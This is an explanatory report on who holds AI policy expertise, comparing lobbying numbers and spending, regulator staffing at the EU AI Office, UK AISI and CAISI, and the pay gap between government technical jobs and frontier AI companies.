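# Who has the expertise to make AI policy: staff, pay and technical knowledge in industry, government and civil society

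## What counts as expertise in AI policy, and who brings it?

AI policy consists of the laws, standards, official guidance and public spending through which governments influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with safety, meaning the risk that a very capable model helps someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or acts in ways its developers cannot control. The people who write or apply safety rules have to understand the technology, but most of those who understand it best work for the companies that build it. Those companies also have more money, and know more about their own products, than the officials who regulate them or the outside groups that try to influence the rules.

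*Capacity* means the staff, money, technical skill, legal powers and access to information that let an organisation do its job in AI policy. A *capacity asymmetry* is a lasting difference in capacity between groups that take part in making the same rules. Concern about government's capacity is about as old as the current wave of AI. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argued that government had too few officials with AI knowledge and that they were scattered across many agencies. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argued that government should have its own testing ability, because an administration that cannot check claims about what is technically possible can give others influence over its decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, still described institutions that struggle to build enough technical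 capacity to engage with AI research.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most comprehensive law in the field. It has two sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and grades them by risk. It bans a short list of uses, puts strict duties on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves other uses unregulated. The second covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every provider of such a model has transparency and copyright duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that providers of models that may pose "systemic" risks, because they are very capable or widely used, should also assess and reduce those risks. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, and the EU AI Office,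 part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models.

### Four kinds of expertise

Technical knowledge covers how developers train AI models and how to test them. A developer first adjusts a model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, until the model predicts the next word of a text well, and then trains it further to behave helpfully and safely. Because nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, someone has to run tests, called *model evaluations*, to find out what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Much of the skill lies in knowing how little a good result can mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They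 still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did, so an official who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

People disagree about how much of this expertise a regulator needs. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate *contributory* expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional* expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and argues that governance today relies on interactional expertise, which is no longer enough as systems become harder to inspect. For example, someone who can follow a developer's account of a test cannot necessarily tell that the test was weak.

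Legal and institutional expertise means knowing how to turn a policy aim into a duty that courts will uphold and an agency can use. Spotting some gaps in a law takes a lawyer more than an engineer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes one such gap. Whether a law covers a company may depend on facts such as how much computing power the company used in training, but the regulator may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York's RAISE Act avoids this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. California's comparable law, SB 53, has no such filing requirement.

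Some AI policy questions need experts from the field at risk. It takes a biologist to judge whether a model's answer would really help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, and a security specialist to judge whether generated code would get past a company's defences. AI companies and outside testers therefore use *red-teaming*, in which people, sometimes including such specialists, play the adversary and search a model for weaknesses. Benchmarks alone are not enough, because models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, and recognising such answers takes clinical knowledge. Policy also needs expertise outside science. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists fundamental rights, ethics, and health and safety among the areas of expertise required of regulators who supervise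 sandboxes, which are schemes for companies to try out AI systems.

The last item, private information, is not strictly expertise, since anyone given access would have it, but it carries the same weight in an argument. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests. The leading companies also run systems internally that are more capable than anything available to the public. They have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model to check, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at the recent rate of about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

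A lack of skill and a lack of information need different remedies. A law can require a company to hand over documents, but it cannot supply people who understand them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI developers and the people who seek evidence from them. Debate has centred on access to models and, increasingly, to data. Expertise, computing power and infrastructure get less attention, although expertise affects even what a party thinks to ask for. Some of what regulators want to know is unknown even to developers, who cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model. Hiring the developers' staff would not remove that uncertainty.

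### The actors

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models. They come closest to having all four kinds of expertise in-house, because they employ the engineers, can hire the lawyers and biologists, and hold the private information. They present their views to policymakers directly and through trade associations, which represent many firms, including some that only buy and use AI. An association's own expertise is legal and political, and its members tell it what a rule would cost them.

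Legislators have the authority to decide, which is different from expertise. They and their staff know law and politics, and most cover many subjects besides AI. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member governments, amend and adopt it. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. State law supplies many of the binding rules there (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

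Regulators apply the law. For the AI Act, these are the AI Office and each member state's market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of ordinary products. A *technical unit* is a team of scientists and engineers inside government that tests AI or advises on it. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models but has no regulatory power. CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the abbreviation CAISSI in autumn 2026.

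Standards bodies write the technical documents that describe how a company can meet a legal requirement. In Europe, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards organisations, does this work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that most of the committee's members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few take part, often because they lack the resources or do not know that they can.

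*Civil society* means organisations outside government and business. Think tanks write analyses and proposals. Advocacy groups campaign, and the better ones know first-hand how a technology affects the people they represent, which laboratory tests can't show. Non-profit research bodies do their own technical work. METR, for example, evaluates frontier models for the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Academics can bring any of the first three kinds of expertise, but they seldom have the computing power or money to study model training the way company researchers do. These groups differ enormously in size.

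### A rule from first idea to revision

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for its officials, divides policymaking into planning, design, adoption, implementation, evaluation and revision. A slightly different division, into agenda-setting, drafting, technical standards, enforcement and revision, shows more clearly where expertise enters. Technical analysis is useful at most of these stages. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists three uses: identifying where government should intervene, judging which options would work, and building the tools to enforce the options lawmakers choose.

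Setting the agenda means establishing that a problem exists and deserves a rule. Technical and field knowledge count most here, together with private information, because the early signs of a dangerous ability may appear only in a company's own tests. In 2025 several developers announced that their new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a dangerous level of capability in those models. Officials knew this because the companies chose to tell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made before there is good evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for that evidence may mean acting too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests easing the dilemma by writing early rules so that they generate evidence. For the AI Act, this stage included an October 2020 meeting at which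 EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI.

Lawyers lead the drafting, but many definitions rest on technical assumptions that may not hold. Some AI rules decide which models need extra care by the amount of computing power used to train them, which is fairly easy to check. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Drafters need an engineer's help to anticipate such changes. The European Commission also has a Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the impact assessments behind its proposals. Four of the board's nine members come from outside the Commission. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council and Parliament agreed on a text on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks.

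A statute will typically require that a system be accurate. The technical standard should explain how to measure accuracy and how much of it is enough. Writing the standard takes engineers, field specialists and months of committee time, which favours organisations that can spare the people. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the AI Act's accuracy standard sets out metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. A voluntary Code of Practice does a similar job for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, more than a thousand participants contributed over nine months, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. The code mostly asks providers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify the choice, so whoever reads the justification has to make the hard technical judgement.

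The enforcer of AI rules needs legal powers, technical skill and the developer's private information all at once. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The replies are useful only if the office's staff can assess them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives a warning from banking. Under Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, large banks had to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators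 mostly could not judge whether those models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the crisis of 2008.

To revise a rule, policymakers need to know how it has worked in practice, which they can learn from regulators, the companies under the rule and the people it should protect. More than 80% of the members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, systematically assess the impact of rules beforehand, but fewer than a third systematically require an evaluation afterwards, according to the OECD's *Strengthening regulatory quality for people, the planet and prosperity* (2025). AI leaves less time for this, since the best systems improve from month to month and a major law takes years. The EU amended the AI Act before its high-risk rules had applied. The AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others,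 and a main reason was that the technical standards were late.

### What makes a safety rule good

To judge whether a gap in expertise has damaged a rule, we need criteria for a good rule. Those in official manuals and academic frameworks overlap a good deal. The European Commission asks whether laws are efficient, effective, relevant and coherent. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for rules that are adaptive, auditable and proportionate. Prabhakar and colleagues ask whether a country's policies govern serious AI risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. For a safety rule, we can reduce these criteria to five questions whose answers an outsider can check.

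- Does the rule address a real risk? Its supporters should be able to name the harm, the people exposed to it and a plausible route from the model to the harm. The harm need not have happened yet.
- Can anyone measure compliance? Two competent assessors who look at the same system should reach the same verdict. When experts tried in 2023 to sort 106 AI uses into the risk categories of the draft AI Act, they could not place nearly 40% of them conclusively.
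- Can an authority enforce it? That takes the power to get information, staff who understand it, and a penalty large enough to matter to a very large company.
- Can officials update it? Details that will age, such as test methods, should sit in a document that someone can change without passing a new law.
- Is the cost proportionate? The expense to companies, users and the state should bear some relation to the size of the risk and to how much of it the rule removes.

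A rule rarely does well on all five. A numerical threshold is easy to measure but goes out of date, while a duty to follow the "state of the art" stays current but people can dispute what it means. Limiting a law to the largest developers keeps costs down, but it may miss a small firm with a highly capable agent. Prabhakar and colleagues say that their scores cover only what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

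None of the five questions is about who likes the rule. Industry's reaction is poor evidence of a rule's quality, because a company may oppose a duty because it is expensive and pointless or because it would work, and may support one because it is sensible or because it would be harder on smaller rivals. A rule that changed after lobbying may therefore have changed for the better.

Dickinson (2026), a sceptical law professor, goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* and doubts that lawmakers should write technology-specific rules except in rare cases. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge such rules require, that large technology firms end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, and that the rules stay fixed while the technology changes. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm, contract and fraud, which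 courts adapt case by case. The difficulty of forecasting is a strong argument against detailed rules, and it is why updating is one of the five questions. It is a weaker argument for leaving the matter to courts, because someone who sues an AI developer needs the same documents, logs and expert help as a regulator and usually has less power to obtain them.

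## How many people work on AI policy on each side?

No register lists everyone who works on AI policy. The best numbers cover lobbyists, because American law requires them to file reports and the EU runs a voluntary register. Government headcounts come from ministers, officials and the press, and most numbers for civil society are estimates. These figures measure different things, so they are more useful for judging scale than for calculating an exact ratio.

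### Lobbyists in Washington

The broadest American count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) uses the reports that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives to count 3,570 people who reported work on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active that year. The number was close to 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024.

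The 3,570 lobbyists include anyone whose report mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres even once in a single quarter. About nine in ten matched because their reports mentioned AI itself. Some lobbyists in the count work on little else, while others raised AI once among a dozen other subjects, so the figure doesn't measure how much time they spend on it. The search also misses some lobbyists, such as anyone who argued about data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form.

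Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying in 2025, counted as pairings of a lobbyist with a client. They had 5,016 pairings, against 1,094 for unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-business clients. Someone with five AI clients counts five times, so the pairings far outnumber the 3,570 people involved, and the share of individual lobbyists working for business may be somewhat different from 82%. All of the 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were companies or business groups, and so were 91 of the top 100.

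Most of those businesses do not build AI. Software and services firms were the largest group, but their 1,448 lobbyists made up less than a third of the corporate total. The rest came from health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business association, had the most AI lobbyists of any client, with 91. Microsoft had 63 and Meta 55.

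Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first three months of 2026, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a bipartisan group that wants to reduce the role of money in politics. Alphabet had 88 lobbyists and Meta 86. Thirty of the 307 work for outside firms that represent two or more of the six companies. The total is slightly more than one lobbyist for every two members of Congress, though the lobbyists cover everything the companies care about, from child safety to trade, not only AI.

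The spending figures are more recent. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put its spending a year earlier at $5.8 million, ahead of Amazon at $4.4 million and Google at $3.6 million. Meta's spending has barely changed, and most of the growth is at other companies. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

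Among AI developers, Anthropic has the steepest recorded rise in lobbying spending. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Munis, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $2 million, bringing its half-year total above the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Part of that money went on defending its own business. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, defence procurement and health care among the subjects, alongside AI safety standards. Shortly before the second-quarter filing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that temporarily took its models offline.

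Outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million in fees for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total includes some fees for other work, because firms do not have to split a client's fee by subject, so a fee for lobbying on both tax and AI may count in full. It leaves out the lobbyists whom companies employ directly, as well as advice that does not involve lobbying. For example, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners helps TurbineOne, a company that makes AI for the military, with its message to Washington but does not lobby for it, so nobody discloses the fee.

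Company policy and safety teams are the largest gap in the data. Lobbying registers list the people who contact officials, but not the lawyers who draft comments on technical standards, the economists who write policy papers or the researchers who design safety tests. These staff have much of the technical knowledge that a company brings to a negotiation.

### Lobbyists in Brussels

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, regularly add up the lobbying spending that companies declare in the EU's Transparency Register. In October 2025 they found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives equivalent figures of €113 million for 2023 and €97 million for 2021. The 2025 total covers 733 registered companies and associations (TechCentral.ie,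 *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels*, 2025).

The Brussels Times, citing the same study, reported that the industry had 890 lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023. The 890 figure counts full-time equivalents, in which two half-time workers count as one, so it measures labour better than the American figure does. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that 437 of the 890 had passes to the European Parliament.

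The same people also lobby on consumer law, telecommunications, privacy and the EU's rules for online platforms, and not all of them represent companies that make technology. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said in reply to the study that her group had grown because manufacturing, defence, health care and finance were becoming digital. That is a fair objection to treating the whole €151 million as Big Tech's money, but the largest American companies have also raised their budgets, according to the register. Meta declared more than €10 million in 2026, over twice its 2020 figure, and Amazon's budget rose by €7.25 million to €9 million.

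LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes serious faults in the register. Joining is voluntary, and companies face no fines for wrong figures. Companies declare spending in bands such as €500,000 to €599,999, and the two groups use the bottom of each band, so their totals are cautious. The groups suspect that many companies declare too little. When they complained to the register's staff in 2025 about entries from all industries, nine companies and associations had to raise their figures, by a total of €2.45 million. But reductions and deleted entries came to more than €45 million, so most of the errors by value had overstated lobbying. For the 2026 ranking, the groups removed 16 of 189 entries because the declared sums seemed implausibly high.

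Meeting records are a useful check because they come from officials. In 2025 company representatives had 40% of the meetings with the European Commissioners' personal staff and business associations had 29%. Non-governmental organisations had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports that American companies made up 9% of the companies in a tally of Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026 but had 19% of the meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings. Participation was more lopsided in the five workshops the Commission held before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the 2025 package that included changes to the AI Act. Of the 138 participants, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society.

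### Governments

Reports give four different staff figures for the EU AI Office, and all of them may be right. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the same unit at a different date or with some kinds of staff left out. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) reports 71 people in that unit and the one for regulation and compliance combined.

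The figure of 71 is the most useful for judging enforcement, because much of the rest of the office does other work, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe. Those 71 people oversee providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, as well as applications that a provider builds on its own model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

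The Commission has advertised more posts. Politis reported about 40 new contract positions across the two units during 2027, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) put the expansion at 38 people. Together with the existing staff of 71, that would make around 110. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). That is more than four times the 36 officials in the article's title and a little over twice the existing staff of 71. AI Founders expects the small team to act mainly on complaints, with little routine checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded continuing criticism of the office's resources in October.

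The AI Act requires each member state to give its enforcement authorities enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, but it sets no minimum number. Each state must also report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' funding and staffing. A small country has to find specialists in AI, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety for this new work while 26 other governments are recruiting for the same skills.

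UK AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and more than 100 technical staff in 2026. It is larger than the whole EU AI Office and probably has at least twice as many technical people as the office's safety unit. But legal power over AI lies with existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices, which apply their own laws to it. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to help all of these regulators build AI skills, about as much as Meta alone now declares for one year of lobbying in Brussels.

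CAISI, which also has no regulatory power, started with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget.

Most countries have nothing comparable. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had joined none. Membership is a poor measure of staff, since a country can sign a declaration without employing any specialists. But a government outside all seven has had no formal part in writing them, and it may have to decide whether to allow a model it cannot test.

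### Civil society

The counts for civil society are the least reliable. The EU register contains fewer than 4,750 non-governmental organisations, against more than 8,250 companies and trade associations, but the register covers every subject, not just AI. Budgets are also hard to compare, because since 2021 organisations that call themselves non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget instead of their lobbying budget. A charity that spends €5 million on research and €100,000 on lobbying would declare €5.1 million, while a company with the same lobbying budget would declare €100,000. LobbyControl wants all organisations to declare the same kind of budget.

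The 1,094 pairings of lobbyists with non-business clients are a generous upper limit on civil society's presence in Washington, because they include universities, which may be lobbying for research grants, and unions, which may care most about jobs. Public Citizen does not say how many of the pairings involved work on safety.

The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety worldwide, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The estimate includes safety researchers at AI companies, so the number outside industry is smaller. It leaves out most digital rights and consumer groups, which work on issues such as privacy and discrimination and would not describe their work as AI safety.

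A few rich donors pay for much of the safety work outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and another major donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Relying on so few donors leaves many organisations vulnerable if one changes priorities, and the Anthropic investments make it easy for critics to argue that the field is not independent of the industry, though neither is evidence that a grant changed anyone's conclusions. Digital rights and consumer groups rely more on foundations, members and, in Europe, some public grants.

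Industry also pays for policy research. LobbyControl says Big Tech funds the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that has urged the Trump administration to fight EU technology laws. In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European business. According to the same analysis, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. An official who counted think tanks or signatures without asking who paid would overestimate the number of independent voices. LobbyControl is a campaign group with a clear position, but anyone can check its claims about funding against the register, where non-commercial bodies must name their main funders.

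### The figures side by side

| Organisation or group | Count | Date | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbyists reporting AI work | 3,570 | 2025 | People who mentioned an AI issue at least once in the year |
| US business clients' AI lobbyists | 5,016 | 2025 | Pairings of a lobbyist with a client |
| US non-business clients' AI lobbyists | 1,094 | 2025 | Pairings of a lobbyist with a client |
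| Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | 307 | January–March 2026 | Federal lobbyists on all subjects |
| Digital industry in Brussels | 890 | 2025 | Full-time equivalent lobbyists on all digital subjects |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | Mid-2026 | All staff |
| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | 71 | July 2026 | Staff in regulation and compliance and in AI safety |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | Mid-2026 | Staff, most of them technical |
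| UK AISI | About 250 | August 2025 | All staff, some 90 of them technical |
| UK AISI, technical staff | Over 100 | 2026 | Scientists and engineers |
| AI safety field worldwide | About 1,100 | 2025 | Estimated full-time equivalents, including some at companies |

### Why published figures clash

The digital industry has 890 lobbyists in Brussels and the AI Office has 71 enforcement staff, a ratio of more than twelve to one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lobbyists work on every digital law and the enforcement staff work on one. The two groups also do different jobs. Lobbyists know the law, the procedure and the people, and Ian Kalin, TurbineOne's chief executive, described the ones the company uses as "expert guides" to Washington, but few lobbyists could design a test for a dangerous capability. A comparison of technical expertise should be between government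 scientists and the engineers and safety researchers inside companies, but the register does not count company researchers. The lobbying figures do show how many people companies can send to a meeting, a consultation or a committee, which also matters.

Counts of the same company's lobbyists can differ by half or more. Public Citizen counted 55 AI lobbyists for Meta and 45 for Google, while Issue One counted 86 lobbyists for Meta and 88 for Google. Public Citizen included people who reported work on AI during 2025. Issue One included every lobbyist the companies hired in early 2026, whatever their subject.

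Totals for European lobbying spending also differ because they cover different numbers of organisations. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report from SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. The ten largest spenders account for €49 million (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*), the 23 that declare at least €1 million each for €73 million, and all 733 organisations for €151 million. Each of these sums has been used as a measure of the technology industry's lobbying. The ten largest spenders account for about a third of the €151 million.

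Estimates of annual spending also depend on which quarter they are based on. Meta spent $7.1 million in Washington in the first quarter of 2026 and just under $6 million in the second. Multiplying each by four gives about $28 million and $24 million a year. Percentage growth is most misleading for companies that started small. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in a year, but Meta still spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

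Comparisons between lobbying money and government budgets are the least reliable. The $130 million in fees for outside firms in 2025 is 13 times the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million in the latest quarter, which at an annual rate is $30 million, or three times the CAISI figure. The whole budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, is over $1 billion a year, far more than either lobbying figure, although most of that money has nothing to do with AI. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should give the year and the funds being compared.

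Industry's lobbyists also want different things, so they can't all be counted on one side. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but company positions are more mixed. In Illinois in spring 2026, Anthropic backed a bill that would make AI developers publish safety plans, while OpenAI backed one that would limit developers' liability for disasters. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The industry is similarly divided in its election spending, which lobbying registers leave out.

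## How large is the pay gap, and how much does it matter?

Governments recruit AI specialists from the same small group of people as the companies they regulate, but pay far less. Most of the difference comes from company shares, which governments and charities cannot offer.

### What each side pays

UK AISI publishes its pay scale in its job notices. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest* for researchers who want to work on controlling AI agents. The salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which employees can spend like any other pay. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, into a pension. For someone at the top level, that contribution is about £21,600, or 15% of the whole salary.

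The EU AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so take-home pay at the top of the EU AI Office and UK AISI ranges is closer than the advertised salaries are. A UK AISI employee on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 (about $119,000) after income tax and national insurance.

Most American federal employees are paid on a common scale, the General Schedule. Its top step in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, or almost exactly £145,000.

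Companies disclose less about ordinary salaries, but reporters have obtained totals. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. According to CTech, these shares came on top of high base salaries, and some researchers and engineers also received one-off bonuses of several million dollars. Anthropic's staff costs were $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Hale (2026) calls this money wages in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, but an average of nearly $1.3 million a year probably includes shares.

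Both company figures are averages over all staff, and a few very large awards can pull an average well above what a typical employee gets. Transformer reported that technical workers at the top companies could easily earn seven figures, and that a few had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Think tanks, advocacy groups and non-profit evaluators have no common pay scale. American charities must list the pay of their directors and best-paid employees in public tax returns, which show the top of each organisation's range but not what an ordinary researcher earns. Charities are not bound by a civil service pay scale, but they cannot offer staff shares as companies can.

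| Employer | Amount per year | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | August 2026 | Salary with technical allowance, before pension |
| EU AI Office | About $55,000 to $120,000 | 2025 | Advertised salary, with low tax |
| US federal scale, top step in Washington | $195,200 | 2025 | Salary |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million | 2025 | Average share award, without salary or bonus |
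| Anthropic | About $1.3 million | Reported November 2026 | Average staff cost, scaled up from one quarter |

### Two years in government

An engineer in a two-year job at the top of UK AISI's pay scale would receive £290,000 in salary and about £43,000 in employer pension contributions over the two years, a total of about £333,000 (roughly $450,000).

Two years of the average share award at OpenAI would be worth $3 million, on top of salary and any bonus. Anthropic spends an average of about $2.6 million on each employee over two years, though the employee receives somewhat less. Taking the government job would therefore cost the engineer roughly $2 million to $2.5 million before tax.

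Shares in a private company can be hard to sell and can lose value, but OpenAI's shares would have to fall by about 85% before two years' worth matched the entire British package.

Government pay looks better to someone who would otherwise work at a university. Transformer described the AI Office's pay as decent by academic standards, and UK AISI's pay scale goes higher. A government unit that recruits from universities may not have to ask anyone to take a pay cut. It is harder to recruit people who know how the largest companies train their models, because those are the companies that pay in shares.

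Public servants may also have to give up shares they already own. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right, and no plausible public salary could make up for a loss on that scale.

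Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market, and OpenAI has reportedly planned to do the same. Staff have a strong reason to stay until their company lists, but afterwards some who have sold their shares may find a government salary easier to accept.

### Legal ways to pay more

Britain routinely uses its exemption from normal pay. UK AISI's technical jobs sit outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, and the allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the salary at every published level. Without it, the best-paid scientists below the leadership would earn about £75,000. The exemption also covers staff who aren't researchers. UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers the same pay scale for a job that does not require a background in machine learning research.

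The top two levels have the same base salary, so a promotion from one to the other raises the allowance but not the pension. That suits someone who plans to stay for two years better than someone who wants a career in the civil service.

The United States has at least two special routes for hiring senior technical staff, according to a 2026 proposal for CAISI's budget by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. One is a separate category for senior scientists and specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The other is the "excepted service", which covers federal jobs outside the ordinary competitive hiring system. IFP argues that CAISI will need these routes to hire senior researchers and team leaders, but it doesn't say how many staff are on them now. For simplicity, its cost estimate assumes ordinary top-step pay for everyone,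 which it acknowledges is too low for senior technical hires.

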